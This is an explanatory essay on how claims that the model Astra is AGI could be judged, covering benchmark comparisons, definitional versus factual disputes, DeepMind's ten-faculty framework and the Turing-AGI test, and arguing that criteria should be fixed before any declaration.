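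AGI Society tried to replace this argument with a comparison, published on September 10. It listed tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and set the public evidence about Astra beside each, though for the Turing test and the original Lovelace test the evidence came from earlier GPT models. It also kept Astra's results separate from those of the stronger internal model that had found the Navier–Stokes proof. Without that separation, a company could collect its best results from several systems and present them as the work of one general intelligence.

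Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. On ARC-AGI-3 it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. AGI Society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, so the comparison can't establish whether Astra is AGI, but it does show which abilities nobody has tested directly.

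### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on what the models can do, because they are about what "AGI" means. They include whether AGI needs a body, its own goals or humanlike learning, and whether the standard should be a typical person or the best specialist in each field. Story could agree with the *Nature* essay about everything a model did and still disagree with it about whether to call the model AGI.

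Other disputes are factual. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh confidently predicts that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to Astra and to eight-year-olds. They can also measure how much a score falls on new questions, whether models can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and how much companies gain from using them.

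Disputes over what the term AGI means matter less for transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. A system could meet that definition even if Marcus, Walsh and Chollet all had good reasons to deny that the system was AGI.

### Proposed remedies

Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, mainly addresses the problem that an AI system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Researchers would test a system on many tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Researchers could then compare Astra's mathematics with its computer use. Its raw scores of 97.6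 and 72.6 percent don't allow that comparison, because one test may be much harder for people than the other.

To guard against leaks, the framework keeps the tasks secret and has an outside party audit them. Developers could still practice on similar tasks, so the auditors would also need to change the formats regularly.

The standard is also stricter than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues say that a system has significant weaknesses if it falls below the human median in even one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one. A weakness should therefore mean a score low enough to cause trouble in ordinary life.

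The larger obstacle is that many of the tests don't exist yet. When Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026, they found large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own knowledge and its limits). Critics say models lack some of these abilities, so a profile built from existing benchmarks would have the least data on the abilities most in dispute.

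*How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes another proposal, the "Turing-AGI Test," in which a judge designs an experience for the AI and a human subject. Neither sees it in advance, so developers would have no particular test to train for. But the result would depend heavily on the judge, as it did in the Loebner Prize, and two systems that faced different judges would be hard to compare.

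CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* describes an article in *Science* that proposes to stop measuring AI against people. Evaluators would instead check, among other things, whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. This would help a hospital choose software, but a government could not use the results to judge whether AGI is close.

None of these tests would stop people from later making the standard stricter or looser. To prevent that, the people who will judge a claim have to write down beforehand what would satisfy them. An expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Scientific American asks how it will decide. If the panel chooses its criteria only after the declaration, its members will already know which tests the system can pass.
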